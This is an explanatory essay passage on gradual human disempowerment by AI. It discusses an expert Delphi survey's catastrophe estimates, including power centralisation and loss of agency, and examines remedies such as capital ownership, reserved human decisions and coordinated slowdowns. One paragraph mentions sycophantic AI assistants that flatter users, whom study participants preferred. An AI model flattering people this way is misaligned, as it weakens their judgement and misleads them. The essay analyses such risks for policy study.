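P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome after a catastrophe. The paper doesn't estimate any of these numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and Q is 99%. The chance of an existential outcome following a catastrophe is then 0.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that people permanently lose their influence without any catastrophe, the total is 1.1%, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss about 91% of the risk.

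### What 272 experts expect by 2030

In their June 2026 survey, Saeri and colleagues asked AI experts how likely various catastrophes were. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey covered 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed every round. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, dividing 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

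The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as "authoritarian lock-in". The experts considered one future in which nobody adds new measures against AI risks and another in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average estimates for the risks closest to the five pathways. The 7% figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a trade publication.

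| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Governance failure | 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 13% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | At least 11% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | At least 5% | 5% to 10% |

The study's experts expected every risk to remain at 5% or more with pragmatic measures, and only five to remain above 10%, including power centralisation and inequality. They expected these measures to cut the risk from competition between developers by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only about two-fifths.

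We can infer little from these numbers about whether the losses would be permanent. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to judge severity by the worst type of harm, so a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. That is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Two million workers who each lost a year's pay of $50,000 would together lose $100 billion, and they might all be back in work the year after.

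The scale is also poorly suited to slow losses. Its ten types of harm include deaths, property damage and loss of privacy. One, damage to democratic norms, covers voter suppression and authoritarian takeover, but none covers losing skills or gradually leaving decisions to AI. An expert who foresaw a comfortable population that still held elections but left every important decision to AI would have struggled to rate that outcome on the scale. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophe may be easier to imagine resulting from security threats than from gradual social change. Overreliance on AI came eighth when experts named the risks that worried them most but only twentieth by severity, perhaps because the scale didn't capture what worried them. So the low figure for loss of agency is weak evidence that the risk is small.

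Other problems could make the estimates too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than good general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. The survey's estimates are also imprecise. For power centralisation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 25%, and it reflects only variation among the experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

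The risks also can't simply be added together, because one event could cause several of them. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, as saying that the study shows what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen. That is a sensible reading. The comparison between risks is more useful than any single percentage, though even the comparison is doubtful for loss of agency.

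### What the remedies would have to achieve

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The survey didn't fill that gap because it included no questions about which measures would work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that safeguards on AI models won't be enough where the problem is concentrated markets or AI replacing workers, and that governments may also need competition policy and labour protections. Several other remedies are available, but each would require something difficult.

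Schemes that give people an income or a share of capital would have to keep working after people had lost the power to insist on them. This is a reason to give people capital rather than a yearly payment, which depends on continued political support, and to act early, while workers can still strike. But ownership protects agency only if it comes with control. Suppose a state bought every citizen shares in the leading AI companies while the founders kept 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's co-founders do on most matters. The citizens would receive dividends but could never outvote the founders.

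Reserving decisions for people would help only if those people had a real choice. An official who has 72 seconds per case and no way to do the work without the software will nearly always approve what it recommends. It would be more realistic to reserve only a few decisions that affect whether people can change course later, such as who may order the use of force and who may change an AI system's goals.

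Requiring a human for only a short list of decisions would also be less of a disadvantage against rivals. If one decision in a thousand had to wait a day for a human, the average delay would be under a minute and a half. In a war, however, the delayed decision might be the most important one, so armed forces would be under the greatest pressure to drop the rule.

To support its users' judgement, AI would have to leave them better able to decide without it, and people would have to choose it over more flattering products. The Turkish tutor that gave hints only partly met the first condition because it avoided the harm of the ordinary chatbot but didn't improve exam results. The second condition is also in doubt, because most people who compared assistants in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the sycophantic one. Schools and employers may therefore be better placed than individual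 users to choose more demanding AI, although better judgement wouldn't restore people's power to strike.

### Slowing down

Slower development would give people more time to notice losses and put the other remedies in place. A slowdown would be worthwhile only if it applied to the whole field, not just one company, and if people used the extra time.

A company that slowed down alone might achieve little. Suppose the leading developer delayed its next model by six weeks, while its closest rival was one week behind and didn't slow down. The rival would reach the same capabilities first, and the world would gain one week instead of six.

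Even six weeks would make little difference to a profession that takes five years to learn. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a moratorium on developing the most advanced AI might be warranted if other measures can't reduce a catastrophic risk. A moratorium could last long enough to matter, but only if all the leading developers observed it.

If the developers agreed with each other to slow down, they might break competition law, which limits agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The risk of being sued could discourage them from even discussing a slowdown.

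But competition law also protects people from one of these harms, because an agreement to slow down could help a few large companies keep out smaller rivals and charge more. Regulators could tell AI companies which safety information they may share, while still forbidding them to divide up the market, instead of exempting them from the law.

A government could avoid the legal problem by requiring every developer to slow down, though Congress has yet to pass any of its main AI proposals. Such a law would apply only within that country, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that a country that restricts dangerous AI may remain at risk if other countries don't. A lasting slowdown would therefore need an agreement between governments, especially those of the United States and China, and some way for each to check what the other was training.
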